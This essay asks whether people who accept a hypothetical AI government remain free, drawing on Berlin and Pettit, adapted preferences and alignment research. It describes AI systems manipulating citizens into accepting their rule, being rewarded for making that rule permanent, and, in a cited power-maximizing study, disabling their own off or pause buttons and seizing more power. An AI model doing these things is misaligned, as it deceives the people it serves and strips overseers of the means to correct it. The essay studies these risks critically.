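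Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which governments use more AI because it works well, people gradually notice that they have lost control, and trust then falls. The research on new policies suggests that people could instead worry most at the start and mind less each year. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely, because it lasted a few minutes and, as the authors note, few people have yet dealt directly with government services that use AI.

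Feeling a loss of control is also different from minding it. Marta could agree that decisions about her life are beyond her control, which is true in her country, and add that this doesn't bother her. Researchers who asked only about the feeling would record her as worried, while those who asked only whether she was content would miss that she knew what she had lost. To find out whether people in her position adapt, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions for years, starting before the handover. They would also need a method that protects people who are afraid to answer, and they would need to ask the same questions in a similar country that kept its elections.

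## Can contentment make a ruled person free?

Even a perfect survey would show only how Marta feels about having no say in public decisions. A defender of the AI system could still argue that her contentment makes her free, because she does everything she wants and nobody stops her. The philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Philip Pettit both reject this kind of argument, for reasons that don't depend on why she is content.

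### The contented slave

Suppose a person is free if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. A slave who wants to leave the estate is then unfree, because her owner has locked the gate. If she stops wanting to leave, the lock no longer stops her from doing anything she wants, so she counts as free, although her owner still has the key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a perfectly contented slave in this position, and adds that we tend to think of slavery as the opposite of freedom.

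Berlin defined freedom in much this way in his 1958 lecture, but he changed the definition when he republished the lecture. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, points out that under the earlier definition, a man who can do little of what he wishes could free himself by wishing for less, and a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want only the life he had invented for them. Berlin thinks such a tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

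Berlin's revised definition counts what people could do without others obstructing them, whether or not they want to do it. Suppose a woman faces four doors and someone has locked two of them. If she loses interest in those two, she is free under the old definition, but under the new one the locked doors still limit her freedom. Like Berlin, liberal theorists have generally held that a person's desire to do something is irrelevant to whether he is free to do it, as Carter and Kramer (2008) explain in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*.

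So to judge whether Marta is free, we don't have to find out whether she adapted, learned something or trained herself not to care, because she can't vote in any of these cases.

But Berlin's revision only partly supports critics of the system. He says that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, because who governs me is a separate question from how far the government interferes with me. If the AI system lets Marta travel, worship and publish as she likes, Berlin could say that she has lost self-government but kept most of her liberty. He thinks the wish to govern oneself is different from the wish for a free area of action, though it may be just as deep.

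### Doors and doorkeepers

In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit argues that Berlin's reasoning should have led him to a stricter requirement for freedom. Pettit begins with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that the closed door of a tennis court is no obstacle to a man until he wants to play. Berlin requires all the doors to be open, including those the man has no wish to use. Pettit also requires that no doorkeeper have the power to close them at will.

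Suppose a man's room has one door to the garden and another to the street, and someone locks the street door. If freedom required only that the door he prefers be open, he could free himself by coming to prefer the garden. Berlin and Pettit agree that he can't free himself by changing his mind, so both doors must be open. But suppose a doorkeeper can lock either door whenever he likes. If open doors were enough, the man could free himself by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving both open. Pettit thinks this is no more plausible than freeing oneself by adapting. He concludes that freedom requires that no one have such power, however they use it.

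| Situation of a man who prefers the garden | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garden door is open and the street door is locked | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Both doors are open, but a doorkeeper could lock either at will | Free | Free | Unfree |
| Both doors are open and nobody could lock them at will | Free | Free | Free |

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this unchecked power domination. He says that one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. It interferes if it removes an option, attaches a penalty to it, misrepresents it or credibly threatens to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak at election time. In his terms, she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with her employer's permission.

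Pettit also holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who discovers years later that another person had this power over her learns that she was less free than she thought. If ignorance doesn't remove the domination, it is hard to see how contentment could.

Berlin counts Marta's lost vote as one closed door, and Pettit adds that a doorkeeper controls all the doors still open to her. Marta can move house and write to the newspaper because the system allows it, and no court or election could stop it from changing its policy. If citizens could vote to end the arrangement, the system's power would no longer be unchecked in this way. *Friendly AI will still be our master* applies Pettit's reasoning to a well-meaning superintelligent AI and concludes that "benevolence is not enough". It compares people under such an AI to pets, which remain pets even when their owners are kind.

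### Is flattery like giving up?

Pettit's second step depends on a parallel between adapting to a doorkeeper and winning him over. The parallel is inexact because successful flattery gets the street door opened, whereas no longer wanting to use the door leaves it locked. Berlin says that people can increase their freedom by removing obstacles, including by persuasion, as when a traveller induces someone to make room for him in a carriage. So he could consistently deny that adaptation makes people freer while accepting that flattery sometimes does.

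Pettit can answer that the flatterer hasn't removed the obstacle, since the doorkeeper may lock the door again tomorrow. In both cases, the man has adjusted himself to a power that is as great as before. This shows that the flatterer is less free than someone with no doorkeeper, but not that he has gained nothing. Most people who had to choose would rather have a doorkeeper who liked them.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, try to explain what is wrong with the flatterer's position while accepting only Berlin's step. They count combinations of actions as well as single actions. Suppose a woman can be polite or rude to the doorkeeper and can then go to the garden or the street. All four combinations are open to her if he has no power over her, but only two are if he locks both doors whenever she is rude. Flattering him lets her go outside,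 but it doesn't make her free to go outside without flattering him.

Carter and Shnayderman use probabilities to handle the case of a kind doorkeeper who needs no flattery. A door he would lock one day in ten is less open than one he would lock one day in a thousand. A slave with a kind master is still less free than other people, because her master may change his mood, sell her or die. On this view, domination is bad for freedom because it makes interference more likely, and we don't need to define freedom as the absence of domination.

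If a doorkeeper will almost certainly never lock anything, whatever the woman does, Pettit still says she is unfree, while his critics say she is very nearly free. Carter and Shnayderman call the equivalent case of a slave "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", since her master would also have to be extremely unlikely to sell her or to die without arranging her release. An AI system might come closer to this case than any human master, because it need not have moods or grow old. But somebody could retrain it or seize control of it, and people in Marta's position couldn't prevent that.

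In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Professor Luck describes an AI that would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere for the right reasons. He argues that if its rule were bad, it would not be because it made us less free. Pettit's critics could partly agree, if such an AI would hardly ever interfere. Pettit would presumably reply that Luck has described an unusually good master. Whether the system has the right aims is a separate question from whether anyone could stop it if it didn't.

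Carter and Shnayderman also argue that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then a man whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife isn't free to take a nap. Pettit can reply that she couldn't do it with impunity. But it is always possible that a group will take over the state and act with impunity, so it seems that nobody could be free even in a well-run republic. List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, take a middle position. They agree with Pettit that freedom must be robust, meaning that it shouldn't depend on other people's goodwill, but they count all constraints as losses of freedom, even justified ones. Carter and Shnayderman think this makes the problem worse, because it no longer matters whether the wife could act with impunity.

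In his 2026 paper, Pettit requires less than complete security. People need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms can supply some of it. This makes freedom possible again, but "enough" is a matter of degree, which brings him closer to his critics. Marta still clearly lacks enough protection, because although the police protect her from her neighbours, nothing protects her from the AI system except its good conduct.

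Her contentment might still matter to Pettit in one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that interference need not reduce freedom if institutions force it to follow a person's avowed interests, and Marta avows that the system serves hers. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit faces a dilemma here, and that one way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. That concession would mean counting the contented slave as free. But Pettit can avoid it by insisting that institutions must force the interference to follow her avowed interests. The system may do what Marta says she wants, but nothing would force it to keep doing so.

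### Self-mastery

The Stoics understood freedom as self-command. In Berlin's account, a tyrant controls a man by threatening his property, his liberty or the people he loves. If the man trains himself not to care about any of these, the tyrant can no longer control him. Berlin calls this a retreat into an inner citadel. It is how Epictetus, a Stoic born into slavery, could feel freer than his master. Some modern philosophers have agreed that we can become freer by desiring less, and the encyclopedia cites John Macmurray as one of them.

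Berlin grants that self-denial can bring serenity and spiritual strength, but he doesn't think it enlarges liberty. He compares it to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off, and calls it a sublime form of sour grapes. Elster would call a Stoic's training character planning rather than sour grapes. That difference matters a great deal to whether the Stoic's preferences are his own, but the training doesn't give him any more options.

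The Stoic view is more plausible as a claim about independence than as a claim about having few wants. Carter and Huseynli (2026), in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty*, observe that Berlin himself links Epictetus more with the independence of the wise person than with getting rid of desires. Pettit's definition of interference gives the Stoics some support, because a penalty changes someone's options only if it matters to her. If the police fine people for criticising the government and a woman doesn't care about money, the fine doesn't interfere with her speech. Self-mastery can therefore make some threats ineffective, but it can't open a locked gate. The AI system doesn't need to threaten Marta to stop her voting, because it holds no elections. Staying calm about one of its decisions wouldn't reverse it either, however many separate Stoics did so.

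Marta probably isn't a Stoic anyway. She is content largely because the hospitals are good and her mother gets proper care, and the system could take both away. If losing them would end her contentment, as it would not end a Stoic's, then her contentment depends on the system and hasn't freed her from its power.

On the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view, a person's attitude matters more. He thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority to another person, which he calls subordination, using the word more narrowly than most. As Pettit reads him, greater power subordinates someone only if it registers in the minds of the people involved, so a weaker person may be able to undo her subordination by refusing to submit. A defiant slave could then be dominated without being subordinated. But contentment isn't defiance, and on Pettit's reading, feeling grateful to the powerful for leaving one alone counts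 as submission, so a grateful Marta might be more subordinate than an angry one. Kolodny also holds that only individual human beings can stand in this relation. If so, the AI system itself could not subordinate her, though anybody who controlled it could.

### Unfree and badly off

None of these arguments shows that Marta's life is going badly. Berlin insists that liberty and happiness are different things. If someone gives up freedom for justice or happiness, he says, the gain may compensate for the loss, but it isn't a gain in freedom. By the same distinction, a loss of freedom need not be a loss of happiness. The encyclopedia notes that a free person can be unhappy and an unfree person happy. Pettit's claim, like Oshana's claim that a contented serf lacks autonomy, concerns a person's position, and we need a further argument to connect that position with her welfare.

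Pettit does say that the basic liberties, such as associating with others and choosing where to live, are important for flourishing. But Marta may be able to do all these things for the rest of her life with the system's permission. If so, someone who cares only about welfare can agree that she is dominated and still ask how being dominated harms her.

One answer is that freedom from domination is itself part of a good life, whether or not a person wants it. Objective-list theorists can say this, but they need an argument for it, and the story of the doorkeeper doesn't provide one.

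Another answer is that the value of a vote, like that of fire insurance, depends on the risk it protects against. Suppose that each year under the AI system is worth 8 to Marta and each year under an elected government is worth 6. If the system never changes, she gets 240 over thirty years instead of 180. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it becomes permanently harmful, after which her years are worth nothing. Her expected total falls to about 206, still more than 180. If the chance is 3 per cent, it falls to about 155, and she would do better with elections. Pettit would call her equally dominated at either level of risk, but someone who cares only about welfare has to estimate the risk.

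## What changes when an AI can produce the acceptance it measures?

That comparison took for granted how much Marta values each year of her life. But a system that makes a country's main public decisions can also affect how much people mind having no say in them. If it then measures its success by asking people whether they mind, their answers will partly reflect its own influence.

### Two weights for the same country

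Suppose a citizen's welfare is her material good (her health, housing and income) plus, when citizens have collective control, the weight she gives to having it. The numbers here are invented, and real welfare may not add up so neatly. Marta's material good is 60 when citizens have control and 70 under the AI system, which runs the hospitals better. She gives control a weight of 20 before the handover and 5 twenty years later, after adapting.

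| Marta's weight for control | Welfare with control | Welfare under AI rule | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before the handover | 60 + 20 = 80 | 70 | Control |
| 5, after adapting | 60 + 5 = 65 | 70 | AI rule |

The hospitals and the elections are the same in both rows. Only the weight has changed, and control wins whenever it is above 10.

An AI that aims at human welfare therefore has to decide which weight to use. It could blend the two, giving the original weight a share *s* of the total. The blended weight is then 20*s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 + 15*s*, which is above 10 only if *s* is more than a third. With equal shares, control scores higher than AI rule, 72.5 to 70. If the original weight gets a quarter, AI rule scores higher, 70 to 68.75.

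The required share of a third depends on how much AI rule improves material good. If the improvement were 12 instead of 10, the original weight would need a share of almost a half for control to match AI rule. If it were more than 20, AI rule would win at any share. A fixed share also may not protect control if Marta's new weight falls far enough. If the original weight gets two fifths, control wins by 71 to 70 when her new weight is 5, but loses by 69.8 to 70 when it is 3.

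### What the system gains when people stop minding

In the table, control is a bonus, so Marta's welfare under AI rule is 70 whatever she thinks of elections. A satisfaction survey would probably register the lack of control as a complaint instead. We can represent this by subtracting the weight she gives control from both totals, which makes her satisfaction 60 with control and 70 minus the weight under AI rule. This doesn't change the gap between the two arrangements. But as the weight falls from 20 to 5, her satisfaction under AI rule rises from 50 to 65, even if the system builds no more hospitals.

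Now suppose that developers train an AI to maximise people's satisfaction twenty years from now. If the weight stays at 20, the AI scores higher by leaving elections alone, 60 to 50. If it can bring the weight down to 5, it scores higher by taking over, 65 to 60. The ability to change what people want can therefore affect whether a takeover happens, as well as what people think of it later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes the general worry that a system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are no longer independent evidence of their welfare.

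An AI could come to produce the acceptance it measures without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever behaviour leads to high scores. The system might, for example, govern well for years, so that people learn their fears were exaggerated, or it might frighten them into saying that they don't mind. If both lead to the same survey answers, both get the same score.

An AI that governs people might also raise its satisfaction score by making its rule look permanent, since people in the speed-limit experiment viewed a restriction more favourably when it seemed certain. This is an inference, because nobody has run such an experiment on the loss of political control. If it is right, training an AI on satisfaction would reward it for removing citizens' power to end its rule.

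### Which preferences should an AI follow?

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as they should, often treat human preferences as the target. Gabriel (2020) gave an early warning about adapted preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which compares several things an AI could follow, from literal instructions to moral values. Quoting Sen, he objects to following the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, partly because people adapt to deprivation. An AI that relied on such preferences might be acting on "heavily compromised" data.

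Gabriel doesn't think it is enough to ask what people would want if they were rational and informed, since a well-informed person can still want something harmful. He is more favourable to objective interests such as health, education and autonomy, and cites work on capabilities in support. But a list of interests doesn't settle how an AI should trade one person's interests against another's. He concludes that we should look for a fair way to choose principles for AI, so that people with different moral beliefs can endorse them on reflection.

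Gabriel worries about adaptation that happens before the AI learns from people. If the AI can also change what people endorse, their endorsement of its principles has the same weakness as Marta's answer to the pollster.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, move further away from preferences. They point out that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. They propose that each AI system meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A hospital system, for example, might have to treat patients by need and explain its decisions. Lowering Marta's interest in elections would not help it meet those standards, unless the negotiators had made her satisfaction one of them.

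This moves the problem to the negotiation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that if the negotiators hold bad values, the procedure may simply endorse those values. It could endorse adapted values in the same way. If Lena's generation renegotiates the standards, its members may see no need for ones that protect elections.

Kazeev and Phan would instead make an AI as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They warn that an AI judged only by outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. An honesty requirement would stop the system from telling Marta that elections never changed anything, but not from making its rule permanent and then truthfully saying so.

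### Whose judgment, and when?

Training methods already favour some moments in a person's life over others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common methods make this choice implicitly and can reward undesirable influence as a result. According to Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), methods that imitate people's behaviour favour their early preferences, while training on people's ratings favours the preferences they have after dealing with the system. In Marta's case, the early preference is 20 and the later one is 5.

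One cautious rule from this work lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. This protects whichever arrangement is already in place. Before the handover, the rule would protect elections, because government by AI is worse at a weight of 20. Twenty years later, doing nothing means leaving the AI in charge, and the rule would forbid bringing elections back because that would be worse at a weight of 5.

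Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so they propose to limit the influence. An AI should try to improve people's lives, but it should not:

- set their immediate wants against their deeper values
- leave them with results that they reject when they look back
- shift their preferences too far or too fast
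- make their factual beliefs less accurate
- close off their options when it is unsure what they want

Kanwal and Tran limit how far preferences can shift from what they would have been under some baseline. They cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose Marta's weight falls from 20 to 5 in equal steps over twenty years, but would have stayed at 20 if her country had kept its elections. If the cap on the gap is 10, the system breaks it in the fourteenth year.

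But the baseline could instead be a country where an AI rules without ever discussing politics. Suppose the weight there would fall to 8 through habit alone. The gap after twenty years is then only 3, and the system stays within the cap. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of the caps. They also admit that comparing with no intervention isn't enough where people's preferences already reflect discrimination or other structural harm.

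The main weakness is that Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement of the results by the preferences people have at the end. Marta endorses the handover at a weight of 5, so the more thoroughly she adapts, the more easily the system passes the test. They mention the option of requiring endorsement over a longer period, which would help if the period included her early years under the system. The protection for people's options may also weaken over time, because it matters most when the AI is unsure what people want, and people in a fully adapted country might give it very consistent answers.

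### Power instead of satisfaction

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids the choice between Marta's old and new preferences. The AI it describes tries to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to find out which goals they actually have. Marta's weight isn't part of the calculation, so the AI gains nothing by changing it.

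For each person, the AI estimates how likely she would be to achieve each goal if she pursued it, then squares these probabilities and adds them up. Someone who can certainly achieve either of two goals gets 1 + 1 = 2, while someone with an even chance of achieving any of four goals gets 4 × (½)² = 1, because squaring reduces the weight of uncertain goals. (The measure of power is the logarithm of this total, which doesn't change the order.) The AI also favors equality, so it can't make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options by giving more choices to a person who already has at least two.

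Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and a green square she wanted to reach. The AI didn't know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This is encouraging, but the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't include power relations between people.

They found less attractive behaviour in other situations. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to achieve more. It might gain more power than they have, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use. It would usually disable a button that could destroy it, and it might disable the pause button too if it judged that it greatly increased people's power. An AI that reasons this way could end up ruling Marta's country for the sake of her power.

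The formula also gives an odd result for elections, because it starts from what each person can achieve. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win and Marta's vote has almost no chance of deciding the result. Each outcome has a probability of about ½ whatever she does, so her total is ¼ + ¼ = ½. If an AI always imposes one party's programme, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and her total is 1. By this measure, she has more power under a predictable decree than in a close election. A fuller model would include other goals that elections help people achieve, but it could still miss much of what voters can do only together.

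Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure collective control more directly, by looking at which groups can settle a decision, how small those groups can be, and what share of their members are people or AI systems. Before the handover, a majority of Marta's fellow citizens could remove a government. In Lena's version of the country, the AI system can settle everything by itself, which is the end point of the model, where a single group decides every question. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary skills and institutions.

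An AI can't improve these measurements by making people content. But they show only how much control people have. Someone still has to decide how much better hospitals would have to be to justify losing that control.

### Can an AI change how much people care?

The incentive matters less if AI systems are bad at changing people's minds. Experiments suggest they are very good at it in open argument but much worse when they have to slip their arguments into everyday conversation.

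Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested both covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some voters unknowingly got a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the normal chatbot for eight more weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

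Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on basic income, the open conversation would mean a shift of about 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would mean a shift of about 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Many people hardly encountered the hidden arguments. Even after the researchers changed the site to encourage talk about economics, 40 per cent of the people using the biased chatbot never saw it mention basic income. But lack of exposure wasn't the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A brief remark in a conversation about household budgets may be less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the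 biased chatbot also found it slightly more biased than users of the normal one found theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

To see what such effects might mean for control, suppose that citizens' weights average 20, with a standard deviation of 10. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would reduce the average to about 19.7, and a shift of 0.36 would reduce it to 16.4. Control would still do better than AI rule in both cases, because AI rule does better only when the weight is below 10. We don't know whether repeated open conversations would reduce it that far.

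Other research confirms that AI is persuasive when people agree to talk. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers. Their advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, since experts with extra coaching could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that there is still no evidence of such persuasion working outside studies.

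*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that may be closer to Marta's case. Talking to an AI made people less confident of their views on issues such as housing and immigration for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that it could make them more confident. An AI ruler might only need to weaken people's attachment to elections, not make anyone enthusiastic about AI rule. But someone can become less sure that elections work well and still care just as much about having them.

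These results are hard to apply to a government. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they would expect smaller effects on a more divisive one. People may be much more attached to elections than to a view on basic income. But the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to be persuasive. A company that tries to manipulate its users may lose them to a competitor, whereas Lena can't switch to another government. And a governing AI may not need to argue at all if people get used to its rule by living under it.

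### Conversations that people rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of influence, in which people hand their judgment over to a chatbot. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace her moral judgment or take over personal decisions that depend on her values. For example, a user might ask Claude whether her boyfriend is a bad person and accept its answer. Another might have Claude write a message to her sister and send it unchanged.

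Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, though that would still be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Milder cases were more common in some areas, and about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher than average share of thumbs up. Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, those in which people had adopted false beliefs still did better than average. Those in which people had acted or made judgments against their own values did much worse, probably because many of these users had said that they regretted it.

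People seem to rate a chatbot lower for harm they notice, but not for a false belief they still hold. An AI that learned from these ratings might stop writing messages that people regret sending but keep confirming their false beliefs. If something similar happened in Marta's country, approval would be least reliable where the system had changed people's views the most.

However, the ratings are limited evidence, because they come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Some people may also want to defer to an AI, and Sharma and colleagues don't assume that this is always bad for them.

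To find out whether training would reward a chatbot for taking over people's judgment, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over someone's judgment, and had it produce 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't reduce the share of harmful replies or increase it much.

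The study also doesn't measure collective control, so it would miss an AI system that had harmless conversations with every citizen but never let them vote. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if they have false beliefs, or if they judge or act against their own values. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not disempowered. Neither is Marta, if she knows what she has lost and sincerely gives it a weight of 5.

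## Should an AI discount people's acceptance of having lost control?

Marta sincerely gives collective control a weight of 5. An AI that aims at her welfare must either use that weight or discount her acceptance and act as if control mattered more to her than she says. It should clearly disregard answers that people give out of fear, but sincere answers like hers are harder to handle.

### The case for discounting

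People may accept AI rule only because they live under it. If their country had handed power to a general instead, they might have come to accept him too, though surveys of people under different regimes don't settle whether they would have. If they would have, their acceptance can't justify the AI's rule, because living under that rule produced it.

The AI system would also be judging its own case. Suppose the manager of a care home surveys the residents about whether she should keep her job, and she also decides which newspapers they read and who visits them. The owners would be unwise to rely on her survey, even if she is honest and kind. They would want someone else to ask the residents, and to know how she had treated the ones who complained.

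Acting on people's acceptance may also remove the means of reversing the decision. The officials who know how to run an election retire, and the parties dissolve. Suppose keeping the voter rolls, the courts and a reserve of human administrators costs each citizen 0.5 units a year, or 15 over thirty years, and that each citizen loses 300 if the country scraps them and people later want control back. Scrapping them then makes sense only if the chance that people will want control back is below 5 per cent. A survey can't establish that, even if every answer is sincere and nobody has adapted, because it measures only what people want this year. The system could therefore count every answer in full and still have good reason not to treat the result as final.

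### Democrats have adapted too

Marta formed her old weight of 20 in a country where everybody voted and teachers told children to be proud of voting. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that years under a successful democracy raise people's support for democracy. If adaptation is a reason to distrust the 5, it seems to be a reason to distrust the 20 too. Distrusting the 20 could change the result in the example with two weights, where elections did better only when Marta's weight was above 10. If the system halves the 20 because she grew up with elections, the two arrangements tie.

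The system couldn't settle the matter by studying Marta's behaviour more closely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss proposals for AI systems to learn people's biases along with their preferences. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate the two, since it fits even the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Marta may be silent about elections because she cares little about control and judges well, or because she cares a lot and has given up. The system has to assume something about the mistakes people make, and that assumption may decide the answer. Gabriel argues more generally that an AI can't learn what is right just from what people choose or believe, because people can be mistaken.

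A defender of elections could answer that people come to value democracy under better conditions. Voters hear democracy's opponents, see governments fail and can elect a party that promises to delegate everything to a machine. Support also grew almost entirely in democracies that performed well, which looks more like learning than resignation. This is a fair reason to trust the 20. But Marta may have learned from good hospitals in the same way, and many people in democracies never seriously consider an alternative, so this argument doesn't show that we should discount the 5.

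A better answer doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose the system equally distrusts the weight given to elections by people who love them and by people who don't. A country with elections can vote next year to let an AI run its hospitals, but a country without them can't vote to take the hospitals back. That is a reason to keep the power to choose while it is unclear which weight is right, even if people who love elections see no more clearly than the others.

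This reason disappears if citizens can revoke the AI's powers. That seems correct, because they have then kept the control that matters. The same reasoning also counts against letting a majority hand over power permanently, so it doesn't defend everything voters might do.

### Who gave the AI that job?

An AI that overrides what people say in order to protect their control is deciding for them. Suppose the system in Lena's country announces that it will restore elections because the 70 per cent of people who accept its rule have merely adapted to it. It would be making the largest public decision in a generation against the stated wishes of most of the population, and justifying it with a theory about their minds that they don't accept.

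An AI allowed to dismiss contentment as rationalization could also dismiss protest as reactance, and tell the remaining 30 per cent that they want elections only because they can't have them.

Designers could guard against this by letting an AI system discount people's answers when those answers would extend its power, but never when they would reduce it. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case even if both sides tell her that they trust her. She gives their trust little weight, but she isn't ruling them by doing so. Under this rule, the system in Lena's country could discount acceptance as a reason to stay in charge, but it would have to give the protests full weight.

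The comparison with the judge is imperfect, because another judge can take over her case the next morning. If Lena's country has no experienced ministers, people could die if it returned abruptly to human government. But collective control doesn't require humans to run everything. Citizens could immediately get back the power to overrule or dismiss the system, and leave it in charge of the hospitals until they decide otherwise. The AI would still be making someone who wanted no elections live with other people's votes, but that seems a smaller imposition than permanent rule, and she could campaign to delegate everything again.

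Ideally, people would set such a rule before they handed over any control. Gabriel distinguishes two aims for alignment. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible account of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, and the maximalist aim is to follow the best account for a whole society. He thinks we may eventually have to go beyond the minimalist aim, but a rule that citizens can always revoke an AI's powers fits that aim well, because nobody has to calculate how much elections are worth to Marta. Giving each AI system norms for its own job, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, would also help, because a system that only schedules operations never has to decide what Marta's acceptance is worth. Separating norms by job is harder in a country where one system already runs everything.

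Outsiders have mistakenly dismissed disabled people's contentment as only adaptation, which is a different reason for caution. An AI that told Lena the same about her contentment could repeat that mistake across a whole population. Lena would also find it hard to answer if the AI treated each denial as another symptom of adaptation.

However, the AI can discount Lena's acceptance without thinking that her life is bad. It can record that she is doing well and still refuse to treat this as permission. A critic who argues this way can no longer say that AI rule has made Lena worse off merely because she adapted to it, and he should drop that claim unless he has other evidence of harm.

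### Five policies

An AI could follow several policies when people say they accept its rule, and these give different results for Marta, Lena and a man called Pavel. This is the Marta who voted for the handover and can vote to end it. Lena was born under a system that nobody can dismiss. Pavel lives in another country and objected when elections ended there. The AI system offered to discuss the change with anyone interested, and after several long conversations he changed his mind, as most people there did. He can't dismiss the system either.

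An AI could take people's acceptance at face value, believing what they say and acting on it. It then needs no theory about their minds and can't use one to dismiss their complaints. This works well for Marta, because voters can correct the result if the survey is misleading. In the other two countries nobody can correct it, and the policy gives an AI a reason to produce the acceptance that keeps it in power.

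**The AI could keep the weights people held before the change.** Nothing it did after the handover could then alter the weights by which it judges itself, but people couldn't correct them either. Swiss men voted against giving women the national vote in 1959 and in favour of it in 1971, so an AI that had kept the weights of 1959 would still have opposed the reform when most voters supported it. The policy would also ignore Pavel's change of mind, even if the arguments that persuaded him were sound. Lena has no earlier weight, so the AI would have to use her mother's, and eventually it would govern Lena's grandchildren by the preferences of people who had died.

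**Discounting only the acceptance that the AI helped to produce** deals with the most suspect influence, but the AI has to know what people would otherwise have thought. Suppose Pavel's weight for control fell from 20 to 5. If habit alone would have lowered it to 12, the conversations account for the other 7 points. Adding them back gives 12, so control does better. If habit would have lowered it to 8, the corrected weight is 8 and AI rule does better. Nobody can observe what Pavel would have thought without the conversations. Researchers could have estimated their average effect by leaving out a random group from the start, but people in that group would still have talked to neighbours who took part.

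It is also unclear when an AI counts as having helped to produce someone's acceptance. If only persuasion counts, the discount may not apply to Lena's acceptance. If everything the system does counts, including running good hospitals, almost all acceptance is suspect, and the policy would treat a true statistic the same way as a threat. Designers could limit the discount to manipulation, but someone other than the AI would have to judge whether its arguments were fair.

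**Restore control for a trial period and ask again.** Lena's country might hold elections for eight years and then ask people whether they want to keep them, so that Lena would have experienced both arrangements before answering. But the first elected ministers might govern badly for lack of practice, making elections look worse than they are. Eight years may also be long enough for people to favour elections just because they have got used to voting. And people may not bother to organise parties if they expect the system to take over again afterwards.

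A more careful trial could give elected councils to half of the country's districts, chosen at random. If people with councils wanted to keep them and people without councils didn't want them, both groups might have adapted to what they had. If both groups wanted councils, that would be much better evidence for elections. But people can't learn from a local council what it is like to control a national government.

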